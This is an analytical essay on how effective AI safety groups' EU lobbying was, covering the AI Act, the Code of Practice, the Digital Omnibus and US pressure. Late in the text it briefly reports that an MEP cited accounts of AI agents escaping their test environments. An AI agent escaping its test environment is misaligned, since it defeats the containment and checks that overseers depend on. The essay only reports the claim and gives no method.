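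Having so few funders can limit where organizations place staff. Talos Network wanted €200,000 from new donors because some government institutions can't or won't accept staff whose salary comes entirely from a single American donor. It said its narrow funding was probably the main obstacle to new kinds of placement.

Coefficient Giving could also spend its AI safety funding on US policy work or technical research, and according to its own grant record, it mostly did.

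### Compared with what?

Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety team made more than $150 million in grants in 2025. MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, gives this figure in *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, a notice for a placement with that team. Even the high estimate of €16 million for EU policy work is only about an eighth of that, and it includes other donors' money. On these numbers, it is hard to argue that EU policy work left technical research short of funds worldwide.

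But the $150 million covers only one funder, and it covers the whole world. The complaint about European organizations is about how people in Europe divided their time, and testing it would require knowing how much technical safety research happens in Europe and how many people do it. This report has no reliable figure for that to compare with the few dozen people in EU policy, nor one for the AI safety field as a whole, so both numbers in any ratio would be guesses.

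Spending by the companies on the other side of the negotiations is easier to measure. The digital industry spent €151 million on lobbying the EU in 2025, up from €113 million in 2023 and €97 million in 2021. These figures come from Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which campaign against corporate lobbying, as reported in Agence Europe's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation is at an all-time high* (2025). They cover all digital laws, not just the AI Act, so they overstate what the industry spent on the Act. Even so, the industry spent at least nine times as much as the safety groups.

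Digital rights and consumer groups also lobbied on the Act, often for stricter rules on everyday uses of AI. The European AI & Society Fund's *5 lessons from our grantmaking and field building to take into 2026* (2026) reports €2.4 million in new grants across Europe in 2025, from a record 325 proposals. That total is about the size of Talos Network's budget. The safety groups therefore had a fair amount of money by the standards of European non-profits working on AI, though the industry had far more.

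### What one more person adds

None of these totals shows the marginal return, which decides whether the investment was too large. A simple illustrative model shows how far the average and the marginal return can drift apart. Suppose the total benefit of EU policy work grows with the natural logarithm of the number of people, *n*:

benefit = *k* × ln *n*

Here *k* is a constant that measures how much there is to gain. Each doubling of staff then adds the same amount, so going from 30 people to 60 does as much good as going from 5 to 10. One more person is worth about *k*/*n*. With *k* = 1:

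| People | Total benefit | Average per person | Value of one more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.61 | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| 25 | 3.22 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| 60 | 4.09 | 0.07 | 0.017 |

The first row uses the 2022 estimate of five people, and 60 is a round number within the range above. Going from 5 to 60 people multiplies the total benefit by about 2.5 and cuts the value of adding one more person to a twelfth of what it was. At 60 people, the average benefit per person is four times the benefit of adding one more, so a funder who expects the next grant to do as well as the average past grant will overestimate its value by a factor of four.

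Suppose each additional person in the best alternative, perhaps technical research, adds 0.04, however many go there. EU policy should then stop growing at 25 people, where one more person would also add 0.04. The next 35 people add 4.09 − 3.22 = 0.87 in EU policy, but would have added 35 × 0.04 = 1.4 in research. This is overinvestment, even though the average person in EU policy adds 0.07 and a researcher adds only 0.04.

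The assumption of logarithmic returns suits some kinds of work better than others. It fits the drafting of a law fairly well, since a fortieth person has few new arguments to offer the negotiators. Success in defending the text against deletion may depend more on how much effort each side makes relative to the other. If influence equals a group's share of all lobbying spending, and industry spends €150 million, then raising the safety groups' spending from €1 million to €12 million increases their share from 0.7% to 7.4%, about elevenfold. The last euro added buys only 13% less influence than the first.

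Neither model is right on its own. The Future Society had two full-time equivalents and got five meetings with commissioners' offices, which would be unlikely if influence closely followed spending. But the choice of model strongly affects whether adding policy staff seems useful. People who think Brussels had enough of them by 2024 are treating policy work as a supply of ideas for which there is limited demand, while those who think it still had too few tend to picture a contest against a much larger opponent.

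The value of one more person can also rise again, because *k* can change. The Commission's power to fine model providers, from August 2026, created new work. A legal analysis of what counts as "adequate" cybersecurity, which had been one more consultation response, could now bear on a real case. If enforcement triples *k*, one more person at a staff of 60 is worth 3/60 = 0.05, which is more than the 0.04 available in research. The right size for the field then rises from 25 people to 75, so a staff of 60 would be 15 people too small instead of 35 too large.

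In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) advertised a Brussels post, paying €75,000 to €135,000 a year, for someone to lead its work on enforcing the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models (*EU Policy Advocate/Lead*, 2025). LawAI's EU team spent the second half of that year working on a detailed legal commentary on the same rules.

The gain would go mainly to people with particular skills, though. Enforcement needs lawyers who can build a case and engineers who can judge a company's safety tests, and a campaigner who is good at getting bills amended may be neither. The gain also depends on the Commission using its powers. If it doesn't, *k* stays the same, and the sixty-first person in Brussels would add no more than before.

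## What safety groups got into the AI Act and the Code of Practice

When the Commission asked for comments on its proposed AI Act in the summer of 2021, several people who worried about advanced AI noticed that the proposal regulated AI systems according to their purpose, even though a model like OpenAI's GPT-3 has no particular purpose. Clarke, Whittlestone and colleagues (2021), in *Submission of Feedback to the European Commission’s Proposal for a Regulation*, imagined a company adapting a general language model for legal or medical decisions. The proposal did not make clear whether that company or the model's developer had to meet the safety requirements. The six researchers, most of them at Cambridge, urged the Commission to settle the question "now, before these systems become more dominant in the market". FLI gave a similar warning that August, as Uuk (2026) recalled in *ChatGPT Didn't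 Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*.

The member states' first response came in November 2021, when Slovenia, which then held the Council's rotating presidency, proposed a new Article 52a on general-purpose AI. According to Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021), the article was meant to leave such systems out of the Act unless someone used them in a high-risk application. Uuk, now FLI's head of European policy, describes the same text as the first hint that general-purpose AI might need its own treatment. That is also true, but it makes the history sound more like steady progress than it was.

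In March 2022, the Future of Life Institute's *Recommendations for a Future-Proof AI Act* proposed three articles of its own, numbered 4a to 4c. Developers of general-purpose systems would have to meet the Act's standards for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, assess foreseeable misuse, and keep checking for new risks. Before release, an officially recognized outside body would also have to help check the developer's quality controls and technical documents.

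Two months later France, which had taken over the presidency, deleted Slovenia's exclusion and added Articles 4a to 4c. Open Future's *French presidency proposal to include GPAI in scope* (2022) reported that these articles covered general-purpose systems that might end up in high-risk uses, and imposed some of the Act's duties on them. The matching article numbers may reflect only where new articles fit in the Act, rather than copying. Similar wording is also unreliable evidence that lawmakers copied FLI, because FLI sometimes copied them. Its definition of general-purpose AI was nearly identical to the one in Slovenia's draft, which it wanted to overturn.

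The Future of Life Institute (FLI) was also open about its allies. Its *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022) credits Axel Voss, a German conservative in the European Parliament, with a version of the idea that the Act should cover general purpose AI systems by default. It credits ALLAI, a Dutch organization that promotes responsible AI, with the argument that leaving developers out would shift the whole burden to the small European firms that build on their models. The harms it describes include extremist content, anti-Muslim bias, leaks of personal data and a chatbot that told someone to commit suicide. The paper doesn't mention biological weapons or loss of control. This focus was probably sensible lobbying, but it makes FLI's requests hard to distinguish from a digital rights group's.

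### What ChatGPT changed

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and the Council adopted its position on the Act six days later. Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?* attributes the rules for general-purpose models largely to the panic that followed ChatGPT's release. It argues that time pressure and "apocalyptic scenarios" led lawmakers to add a new section to a nearly finished law when they should have started a separate one. If this is right, the safety groups succeeded mostly because of good timing.

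The dates support only part of this. Member states had already agreed to put duties on providers of general-purpose systems, so ChatGPT can't explain why the Act covers them. But the Council's version was fairly modest. It focused on systems that might be used for high-risk purposes and let the Commission adjust the requirements later. In June 2023 the Parliament went much further and wrote requirements for the underlying models directly into the law, to apply before anyone builds a product on them. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) compares the two approaches. The stricter tier for the most capable models came later. Uuk accepts that the urgency after ChatGPT shaped the Parliament's position, but he thinks people had known about the gap since 2021 and ChatGPT made it "politically impossible to ignore".

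The two explanations also overlap, because FLI was part of the public reaction to ChatGPT. In March 2023 it published an open letter, signed by Elon Musk among others, calling for a six-month pause in AI development. Silicon Continent counts that letter among the causes of the alarm. Far fewer people would have read the letter without ChatGPT, but it may also have widened the worry about ChatGPT beyond homework and copyright.

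Groups with different concerns also wanted the Act to cover general-purpose models. *General Purpose AI Poses Serious Risks*, which Kak and Myers West (2023) wrote with other researchers, argued in April 2023 that the Act must not exempt these models, and more than 50 people and organizations signed on. Mark Surman, then president of the Mozilla Foundation, was thinking of chatbots in healthcare and banking, and wanted people to focus on regulation "rather than being distracted by hype". Even if no safety group had worked on EU policy, the Act would very likely have covered general-purpose models in some form.

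### The fight over the most capable models

The Parliament had wanted rules for all foundation models. On 27 September 2023, The Future Society's *Heavy is the Head that Wears the Crown* proposed duties that grow with a model's capabilities. The lightest would apply to more than 400 providers of generative AI systems, heavier ones to about 14 providers of general-purpose models, and the full set to about 10 providers of the most advanced. Regulators would sort models by training compute, as a stand-in for how general their abilities are.

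Within a week the Commission floated "a two-tier compromise solution" in the trilogue, the closed negotiations between Parliament, Council and Commission. The Future Society could fairly see its influence there, but so could Open Future, which noted the resemblance to its own July paper in *Commission proposes a “two tier compromise solution” for foundation models* (2023). The legal scholar Philipp Hacker had suggested three layers of rules before either tiered deal was proposed.

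Spain, which held the presidency by then, developed the idea in a Council of the EU note of 17 October. Providers of "very capable" models would have to notify a new AI Office, which could suspend a model as a last resort. Outside testers from an official register would regularly probe general-purpose systems with at least 10,000 business users or 45 million individual users. The note based the compute measure on unnamed "very recent research".

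In *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI* (2023), Google asked the negotiators to reject the separate tier for systems used at scale and warned against hasty changes. A deal on some form of tiers still looked close after the talks of 24 October, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023), and the Parliament gave up its plan for rules covering every foundation model.

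France, Germany and Italy then opposed binding rules for these models. Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023) reported that they wanted "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct, initially without penalties. The French developer Mistral had complained loudly about the cost of compliance. FLI had tried to answer this kind of worry in advance. In *FLI Position Paper*, Brakel and Uuk (2023) argued that investment in computing power, data and talent, rather than regulation, would decide Europe's future in AI.

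Many others besides the safety groups resisted the three governments. On 1 December Stanford CRFM (2023), a research center on foundation models, listed the various parties' positions. The Parliament, the Commission and Spain all wanted requirements of some kind, as did the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, the Ada Lovelace Institute, the AI Now Institute, much of the creative sector and the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small technology firms. DigitalEurope, whose members include large model developers, opposed a two-tier regime.

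Spain's compromise of 28 November already contained most of what became the systemic-risk chapter, including the option of using a code of practice to show compliance. It no longer included the outside testers or the tier that Google disliked. Google can therefore claim credit on the same grounds as The Future Society, since it asked for something and the draft changed accordingly a few weeks later.

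In that draft, the Council of the EU set the compute threshold at 10^26 operations, the same figure as in a US executive order from the previous month. The political agreement in December lowered it to 10^25, but the drafts don't show who asked for the change. At the time, the lower threshold probably covered GPT-4 and perhaps Google's Gemini, while the higher one might not have covered any released model. This may have been the most useful edit of the negotiation for the safety groups, though it matters less now that training runs have grown.

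### How the Code took shape

The Act leaves most of the detail on systemic risk to the Code of Practice. In early 2025, CSIS's *Talks on the EU AI Act Code of Practice at a Crucial Phase* called it "a terrible mistake" for people outside Europe to treat the law as settled, because the main dispute was over the Code.

Nearly a thousand stakeholders took part in the Code of Practice process, but a much smaller group of chairs and vice-chairs wrote the text. Three working groups dealt with systemic risk. Bengio chaired the group on technical safeguards. Matthias Samwald, an AI researcher in Vienna, chaired the one on risk assessment, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, chaired the one on companies' internal governance. One of Schaake's vice-chairs was Markus Anderljung, who had co-written the 2022 paper on the Brussels effect and AI. Christoph Winter, the director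 of LawAI, was a legal adviser to the AI Office on the Code.

These people and the lobby groups had overlapping professional networks. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer et al., 2024) examines which safeguards might work against the risks that the Code was meant to address. One co-author, Rishi Bommasani of Stanford, also had a role in drafting the Code. According to the paper's disclosure, the work began before he took that role and was unrelated to it. There is no reason to doubt this, but a negotiator from a digital rights group would have had fewer co-authors among the people drafting the Code.

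Torchio and Goodger (2025), in *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, traced the changes between drafts of the Code of Practice for the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank. They thank experts from Pour Demain and FLI for their contributions, so their account isn't entirely independent of those groups. The first draft listed six systemic risks. The second ranked them, keeping nuclear risks and loss of human oversight as systemic but reclassifying risks to fundamental rights and public security as "additional risks for consideration". The third draft kept the ranking and made the lower group sound even more optional. Critics accused the drafters of putting corporate interests ahead of human rights.

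The final text of July 2025 dropped that ranking. It still names four risks that every signatory must assess: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Signatories must also check whether other risks, such as those to mental health or fundamental rights, are systemic. This was a partial victory for the rights groups, but safety groups had wanted all four risks on the fixed list.

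The safety groups also lost whistleblower protection, which FLI had asked for in 2022. Torchio and Goodger found that the drafters removed it from the final Code. They also note that the Commission became less open in the last months of drafting, and that it held separate meetings and workshops with companies.

The forum post *The EU Is Asking for Feedback on Frontier AI Regulation* (spring 2025) complained that the Code's third draft was vague about misalignment and never mentioned interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. A commenter from a safety organization replied that the Code is supposed to prescribe outcomes, and that interpretability techniques weren't yet good enough to make mandatory. The commenter also thought that most of the Code outside the copyright chapter matched safety policies companies had already written. To that extent, the groups had turned voluntary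 promises into something a regulator can check, which is useful but adds less than a new safeguard would.

### Three requests and what became of them

**Outside evaluation.** FLI's 2022 proposal would have required an outside check of every general-purpose system before release. The Act requires no such check for general-purpose models. The Code requires independent external evaluation only for new models with systemic risk, and it exempts those that are "similarly safe" to a model that already complies. The company chooses the evaluators, who cannot block a release. Torchio and Goodger expect the exemption to matter less than it seems, because companies like to advertise each new model as a big step beyond the last.

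**Incident reporting.** The Commission's original proposal already required reports of serious incidents with high-risk systems. Clarke and colleagues wanted to use those reports to build an anonymous European database of AI safety incidents, so that the whole industry could learn from them. The Act instead extends the reporting duty to models with systemic risk. The Code turns the Act's "without undue delay" into deadlines, from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to someone's health. This gives regulators more information than the Cambridge researchers asked for, but gives other developers less. Some of the information may reach regulators late, because a company doesn't have to submit its full report on a model until it releases the model.

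**Risk thresholds.** The International Center for Future Generations, as CFG then called itself, argued for "definitive risk thresholds" to help prevent the development of excessively risky systems. Setting a threshold means deciding how much risk is acceptable. AIGI (2025), an Oxford research group, made this point about risk tiers, which link each level of expected harm to particular safeguards. It also noted that the draft Code explicitly called for them. The final Code keeps the tiers but lets each company define them and set its own criteria for acceptable risk. Companies have to justify their choices to the AI Office, so the quality of the thresholds depends on how hard the Office challenges those choices.

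### Posts inside the institutions

Some people from this field now help apply the rules. The Scientific Panel, which can alert the AI Office to a dangerous model, has 60 members, none of whom may have ties to AI providers. Its chair is Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, one of the six researchers behind the Cambridge submission of 2021, and its vice-chair is Nicolas Moës, who worked on The Future Society's blueprint for tiers. Uuk reported that both appeared in those roles at an EU meeting in November 2026.

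The AI Office employs more than 125 people, and one of its units deals with AI safety. In *Is effective altruism's catastrophist risk agenda shaping EU AI enforcement?*, a comment piece for the regulatory news service MLex, Bertuzzi (2026) writes that many officials in that unit have links to effective altruism. Bertuzzi thinks the movement's focus on catastrophes holds increasing sway there and could influence how the EU regulates AI companies. "Many" is imprecise, and a link can mean anything from a single fellowship to years of close involvement.

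People who come to AI from human rights worry that officials concerned mostly with rare disasters may overlook harms that are already happening, such as large-scale discrimination. The ranking in the Code's second draft shows that this concern has some basis. A small office also has to choose which questions to ask a company first, so its staff's priorities matter even if the legal text treats all systemic risks alike.

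The usual reply is that other parts of the EU system deal with those harms. The Act has separate rules for AI in hiring, credit and education, and national authorities supervise most of them. No EU body other than the safety unit has the specific task of checking whether a frontier model could help someone make a biological weapon. The reply seems mostly right where those separate rules are in force, but the Digital Omnibus has delayed the ones on high-risk uses. For now, the safety unit is enforcing its part of the Act, while much of the part that matters most to the rights groups does not yet apply.

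These posts fit the 2022 prediction that EU work would build political capital. They are also easier to trace to particular people than a clause in a law. But the Commission might have found equally good experts elsewhere, and someone with a background in effective altruism could have joined the AI Office without any lobbying by FLI or The Future Society.

### Who deserves the credit

According to his biography, Uuk "contributed to shaping" the Act's provisions on general-purpose AI and systemic risk. This is very likely true, but it would also be true of many other people, including some who wanted weaker provisions.

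Soon after the December 2023 agreement, a member of Open Philanthropy's policy staff summarized online what people worried about catastrophic risk had hoped for. They wanted rules for all sufficiently capable models (including open-source ones), extra duties above a compute threshold, and an AI Office with enough freedom to require tests for dangerous capabilities. They got a good part of this, and readers of the summary disagreed about why.

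One commenter emphasized the public campaign against the French and German position, which used open letters, op-eds and famous names. The commenter suggested that many people would achieve more in campaigning than in policy research, but admitted that the effect of any one campaign is hard to know. The staff member doubted that effort should have shifted away from the research behind the proposals or from in-person work in Brussels. They thought FLI and The Future Society had complemented each other, because the pause letter started a public conversation that made The Future Society's meetings with policymakers more productive. This is plausible, though the staff member's job was to fund this kind of work.

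The difficulty is partly mathematical. Suppose five organizations ask for the same provision, each has an independent 30% chance of persuading the negotiators, and one success is enough. The chance that the provision gets in is

1 − 0.7^5 ≈ 0.83.

Without any one of the five organizations, the chance would still be 1 − 0.7^4 ≈ 0.76. Each of the five helped to win something that was very likely to happen, but added only about 7 percentage points to its chance. If two of the five are safety groups, together they added about 17.5 points. The numbers are invented, but something like this probably applies to the basic decision to regulate general-purpose models, which had many supporters.

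The questions on which those supporters disagreed are more informative. Stanford CRFM wanted to define the top tier by a model's demonstrated impact on society, which regulators might measure by its number of users, while The Future Society preferred training compute. The choice matters a great deal for catastrophic risk because a model can be dangerous before it has any users. The Act's main presumption is based on compute, which makes it more likely that safety groups influenced the choice, although using compute was also a popular idea in Washington at the time.

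The case for influence is even stronger for the Code's Safety and Security chapter, because researchers from this field helped write it. Their involvement also affects how much further lobbying could have added. In the discussion under *The EU Is Asking for Feedback on Frontier AI Regulation*, a commenter from a safety organization disagreed that the EU was hearing too little about AI safety. The commenter said that many safety organizations had already supported the Code and that almost all the chairs and vice-chairs were respected governance researchers. More feedback would still be good, they wrote, but the area wasn't neglected.

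## The Digital Omnibus and pressure from the US government

The AI Act had been in force for less than 16 months when the Commission proposed to amend it. Pressure had built up over the summer of 2025, when CEPA, a Washington think tank, reported that Swedish prime minister Ulf Kristersson had become the first EU leader to call for a formal pause, describing the rules as "confusing" without common technical standards. A Czech deputy minister wanted to give companies more time, and Spain's digital minister preferred streamlining to a full rollback. CEPA expected a delay of 12 to 24 months to the rules on high-risk uses and to the duties on general-purpose models, which were due to start that August. It was about right on high-risk uses but wrong on general-purpose models, and the reason it was wrong is important for judging what the safety groups' spending achieved.

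### What the Omnibus changed

The Commission published its proposal on 19 November 2025, in a package that also covered privacy, cybersecurity and data law. The AI part moved much faster than the rest. The EU institutions separated it from the package so that it would take effect before 2 August 2026, when the high-risk rules were due to apply, according to *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, a summary by the law firm White & Case. Parliament and Council reached a provisional deal on 7 May (Digital Policy Alert, *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*). Parliament approved the law on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, and the Council followed on 29 June. The law entered into force six days before the high-risk rules were due to apply.

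| Rule | Before the Omnibus | After the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software | Apply from 2 August 2026 | Apply from 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices | Apply from 2 August 2027 | Apply from 2 August 2028 |
| Marking AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | Apply from 2 August 2026 | Apply from 2 December 2026 |
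| AI literacy of staff | Companies must ensure it | Companies must take measures to support it |
| AI-generated sexual images of real people without consent, and child sexual abuse material | No specific ban | Banned from 2 December 2026 |
| Duties on general-purpose models | Apply from 2 August 2025 | No change |

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Omnibus itself, justifies the delays by citing late technical standards and member states' slowness in setting up their authorities. The Commission had first proposed that the high-risk rules start only after it issued a decision confirming that standards and other aids were available, according to a legal summary on Mondaq. The final law has fixed dates, so another delay would need another law.

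For some products, though, the delay could last indefinitely. A high-risk system that goes on sale before the new dates doesn't have to comply unless its design changes significantly. A company that launches a hiring tool in November 2027 could keep selling the same design for years without complying. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

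The Omnibus also stops the Act from applying directly to machinery and leaves the Commission to write equivalent requirements into machinery law. In other regulated sectors, the Commission can exempt products from parts of the Act where existing product law gives at least the same protection. Medium-sized companies get some of the relief that small ones already had.

The new bans make the law stricter, and they cover more than their popular name, the "nudifier" ban, suggests. They apply to tools built to produce such images and to any other AI system that can foreseeably and repeatedly be made to produce them and lacks reasonable safeguards. The law's examples of safeguards include cleaning the training data, training a model to refuse and filtering its output. Developers of general image generators therefore have to consider misuse before release, and safety groups want a similar requirement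 for AI misuse involving biological weapons.

The other change in this direction made the AI Office the only supervisor of most AI systems whose provider also built the underlying model or belongs to the same corporate group as the model's developer. One example is an assistant that OpenAI builds on its own model. The Office also supervises AI in very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities still supervise several areas, including regulated products, law enforcement, border control and the courts, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*.

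For the systems it supervises, the AI Office can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and order access to the system. It can make a company's promises legally binding. It can also impose penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover for each day a company fails to comply.

These powers apply to AI systems. The duties on general-purpose models are enforced under separate articles, which the Omnibus did not amend. This separation may matter less in practice, because the AI Office can use what it collects for any purpose under the AI Act, which seems to include judging the model inside a chatbot it has inspected. The Act also now states that the Office "shall be allocated adequate resources", although the EU still decides the amount in its ordinary budget negotiations.

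*EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, from the law firm Steptoe, confirms that the duties on general-purpose models did not change. A related provision did, and the Commission can no longer approve a code of practice by a formal legal act that gives it general validity across the EU. It now only assesses whether a code is adequate and publishes the result. The Omnibus justifies this change on the grounds that codes have "limited legal effect". This is a small loss for safety groups because it removes one way of making the Code of Practice more than a voluntary document.

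### Critics on both sides

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and the changes "more cosmetic than real". In this view, the EU gave itself more time but left the substance unchanged. White & Case's advice to clients supports part of this view. The firm warns that the extension doesn't materially reduce the work companies have to do.

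Silicon Continent had made a similar complaint earlier. Its main example was an American entrepreneur whose software adapts lessons to each child and who planned to stay out of Europe because the Act treats such software as high-risk. It also quoted Gabriele Mazzini, the principal drafter of the Commission's original proposal, who now wants to stop the law and undo the parts that already apply, or at least change it substantially.

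Many companies were unhappy too. *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* (Stan, 2026) summarized Politico's interviews with 17 companies, consultancies and trade bodies about the EU's simplification laws in general. The interviewees found the process slow, costly and complicated. An executive at the chemicals company INEOS said the EU was "hardwired" to create rules and bad at removing them.

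Digital rights groups thought the law went much too far. *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) from EDRi, a European network of such groups, argues that the Omnibus weakens the Act and should not have existed in this form, because lawmakers reopened a hard-won compromise before some of its most important parts had started to apply. EDRi also expects the result to encourage more industry lobbying and to set a precedent for the rest of the digital package. The European consumer organization BEUC had opposed the delays during the negotiations. Its *Next steps AI Omnibus* (2026) asked that any delay at least be unconditional and non-renewable. The fixed dates made the delay unconditional, but lawmakers can still vote for another one.

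EDRi is right that the Omnibus weakened the high-risk rules. Sixteen months without protection is a loss for someone rejected for a job by a biased system in 2027, and the exemption for older designs makes it worse. Raposo is also right that most of the duties still exist on paper. But the two sides disagree mainly about hiring software, medical devices and schools. Silicon Continent complains about the hundreds of pages of guidelines and codes for general-purpose models, but its most detailed example is a high-risk use. Someone who cares mostly about catastrophic risk could accept nearly everything both sides say and still conclude that the rules on frontier models became slightly stronger, because the supervisor of those models gained powers.

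### The withdrawn liability directive

The clearest loss came earlier, in February 2025, when the Commission announced that it was giving up on the AI Liability Directive. It had proposed the directive in 2022 to help people claim compensation for harm caused by AI. A victim often has to prove that a company was at fault and that the fault caused the damage, which is hard when only the company knows how its system works. The directive would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence and, under certain conditions, presume the causal link.

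For people worried about frontier models, liability has an advantage over a list of duties. A regulator has to anticipate a risk before it can require a test for it, whereas a developer that expects to pay for damage has a reason to look for risks nobody has listed. But the directive concerned claims for ordinary damages, and no company could pay for a catastrophe, so the threat of a lawsuit is weakest for the worst outcomes. The directive would probably have helped most with smaller incidents, such as an AI agent breaking into a hospital's computers.

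Mügge and Saari (2025), in *The EU AI Policy Pivot*, attributed the decision less to a coordinated push for deregulation than to the Commission's inability to find enough support. The timing still makes American pressure look like an obvious cause, since Vice President JD Vance attacked foreign regulation in Paris that same month. The Commission continues to give much the same explanation as Mügge and Saari. Soares (2026), in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*, reported that Commissioner Jozef Síkela told Parliament in October 2026 of "a big reluctance by the Council" to continue. Síkela's statement alone would be weak evidence, because the Commission has been accused of giving in to Washington and has an interest in blaming the member states. It is more believable because two outside researchers, one of them at the AI Now Institute, reached a similar conclusion.

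Members of Parliament have since asked the Commission to revive the directive. Síkela pointed to the AI Act and a revised law on defective products as partial substitutes. Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, answered in an interview that fines under the Act can punish a company without compensating anyone. He is right, so safety groups put most of their effort into a law that relies on regulators being willing to act, and the directive that would have let victims seek compensation themselves was lost. More lobbying probably could not have saved it, because the resistance came from national governments, where these groups had few people.

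### Did the safety groups lose leverage?

The frontier rules survived the Omnibus, but this doesn't show that safety groups saved them, because most of the prominent demands in 2025 and 2026 concerned other parts of the Act. Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister whose 2024 report on competitiveness started much of this debate, asked the EU in September 2025 to suspend the high-risk phase. The industry federation DigitalEurope, in *AI omnibus a necessary pause to enable real simplification* (2026), wanted to abolish registration requirements, report incidents through a single entry point and remove "low-value ancillary obligations". The final law shortens one registration form but keeps registration.

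Industry concentrated on the high-risk rules because they affect every company that builds or uses AI for hiring, credit, education or medical devices, including many European ones. The duties on models with systemic risk affect a handful of developers, most of them American, and the largest had already signed the Code of Practice. A French or German minister who wanted to help domestic industry therefore had far more to gain from delaying the high-risk rules than the systemic-risk duties.

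The official reason for the delay, that companies had no standards to follow for high-risk systems, didn't fit the frontier rules either. Frontier developers had the Code from 10 July 2025, three weeks before their duties began. Draghi asked for a pause on high-risk systems, but he said in the same speech that codes signed by most major developers had helped clarify responsibilities. This is probably the best argument for crediting people from the safety field with the survival of the rules, since several of them helped write the Code. If it had come out six months later, general-purpose models might well have been in the Omnibus too. CEPA's forecast suggests that informed observers thought a delay was likely.

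Inertia also helped. Margrethe Vestager, who steered the original law through the Commission, warned in 2025 that reopening it too soon would erode public trust. Axel Voss, the conservative member of Parliament whom FLI had counted as an ally in 2022, said that constant talk of rewriting the Act created uncertainty. Silicon Continent gives a less flattering explanation, that officials and lawmakers who fought over the law's smallest details don't like to admit a mistake. Either way, a rule already in the law has a large advantage over one that somebody still has to propose. This makes the early lobbying look better, because the groups got their text in before the political mood changed.

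It makes the later defensive work harder to value. Suppose there was a 30% chance that governments would make a serious attempt to weaken the frontier rules during the Omnibus negotiations. Suppose also that the rules would have survived such an attempt with a probability of 0.7 if safety groups were there to defend them and 0.4 if they were not. The defenders then raised the chance of survival by

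0.3 × (0.7 − 0.4) = 0.09,

or 9 percentage points. If no attack comes, they seem to have achieved nothing, much as a fire brigade does in a year without fires. The numbers are invented, but 30% is hardly excessive after the autumn of 2023, when France, Germany and Italy turned against binding rules within a few weeks. Some people had to stay in Brussels to watch the file. It doesn't follow that several dozen did, because a small team can raise the alarm and call in allies.

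The claim that safety groups lost leverage is more convincing if leverage means the ability to win something new. The groups mainly used their letters of summer and November 2026 to ask the Commission to use powers it already had. In the November letter, as Uuk summarized it, they also asked the EU to build the capacity to check what developers declare about their computing power and test results. That capacity would make existing duties more meaningful, but the request is still mostly an argument for carrying out the 2023 deal.

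There is little public record of the safety groups' involvement in the Omnibus negotiations, and no clause of the final law can be clearly attributed to them. The provision closest to their interests is probably the one on resources for the AI Office, but anyone who wanted the Act to work could have asked for it. The expanded powers over AI systems also serve the groups' interests, but the Commission had its own reasons to want them.

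The ban on sexual deepfakes shows that a simplification law could still include new restrictions. Negotiators added the ban because the harm was visible and hardly anyone would defend such deepfakes in public. Mandatory outside testing of frontier models would have had powerful opponents, and before the incidents of 2026 its supporters had few victims to point to. New rules were still possible in this political climate, but they depended on a kind of public alarm that policy papers rarely produce.

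The incidents have since changed the discussion in Parliament. In the October debate that Soares covered, Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of Parliament, cited reports of AI agents escaping their test environments as a reason for stronger safeguards. Voss, a conservative who had helped defend the Act against rewriting, called for an international inspection regime with mandatory testing before release, incident notification and liability rules. These are close to what FLI asked for in 2022. But Arba Kokalari, the Swedish center-right member who had helped lead Parliament's work on the Omnibus, accused the left of living on a "different planet" for wanting more regulation while European developers fall behind. A majority for new EU duties on frontier models doesn't look close.

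The defensive work also isn't over, because the rest of the digital package is still under negotiation and EDRi expects further attempts to reopen EU digital law. A group that wants to keep the frontier rules has to follow each of these proposals, even if most prove harmless.

### Threats from Washington

Vance's speech at the AI summit in Paris in February 2025 was the first big public attack on European regulation by Trump's second administration. He warned that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry, and complained of "onerous international rules" for American companies. The laws he criticized by name were the Digital Services Act, which governs how online platforms handle illegal content and other risks, and the GDPR. Around the same time, the White House was preparing penalties for foreign governments that tax or fine American technology companies. These penalties also mostly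 concerned laws other than the AI Act.

The liability directive ended that month, and Mügge and Saari noted that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, also promised that the Code of Practice would mostly "help and support" AI companies. But European companies were asking for looser rules too, and regulatory fatigue had been growing in Brussels for years. At the Paris summit, industrial groups pledged €150 billion of investment in AI, and technology executives and European leaders discussed how to simplify AI regulation drastically. Mügge and Saari thought that looser rules might be meant to help European firms, even if they looked like a concession to American ones.

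In April 2025 the US government objected directly to the frontier rules, when its mission to the EU wrote to the Commission and several European governments to oppose the draft Code in its existing form. Of all the episodes, this one had the best chance of affecting frontier AI, because the Code was still being drafted. The final Code was weaker in places, most clearly on whistleblower protection, but American developers were also lobbying for a lighter Code, so it is hard to say how much the letter contributed. The letter did not stop the Code, which kept its Safety and Security chapter.

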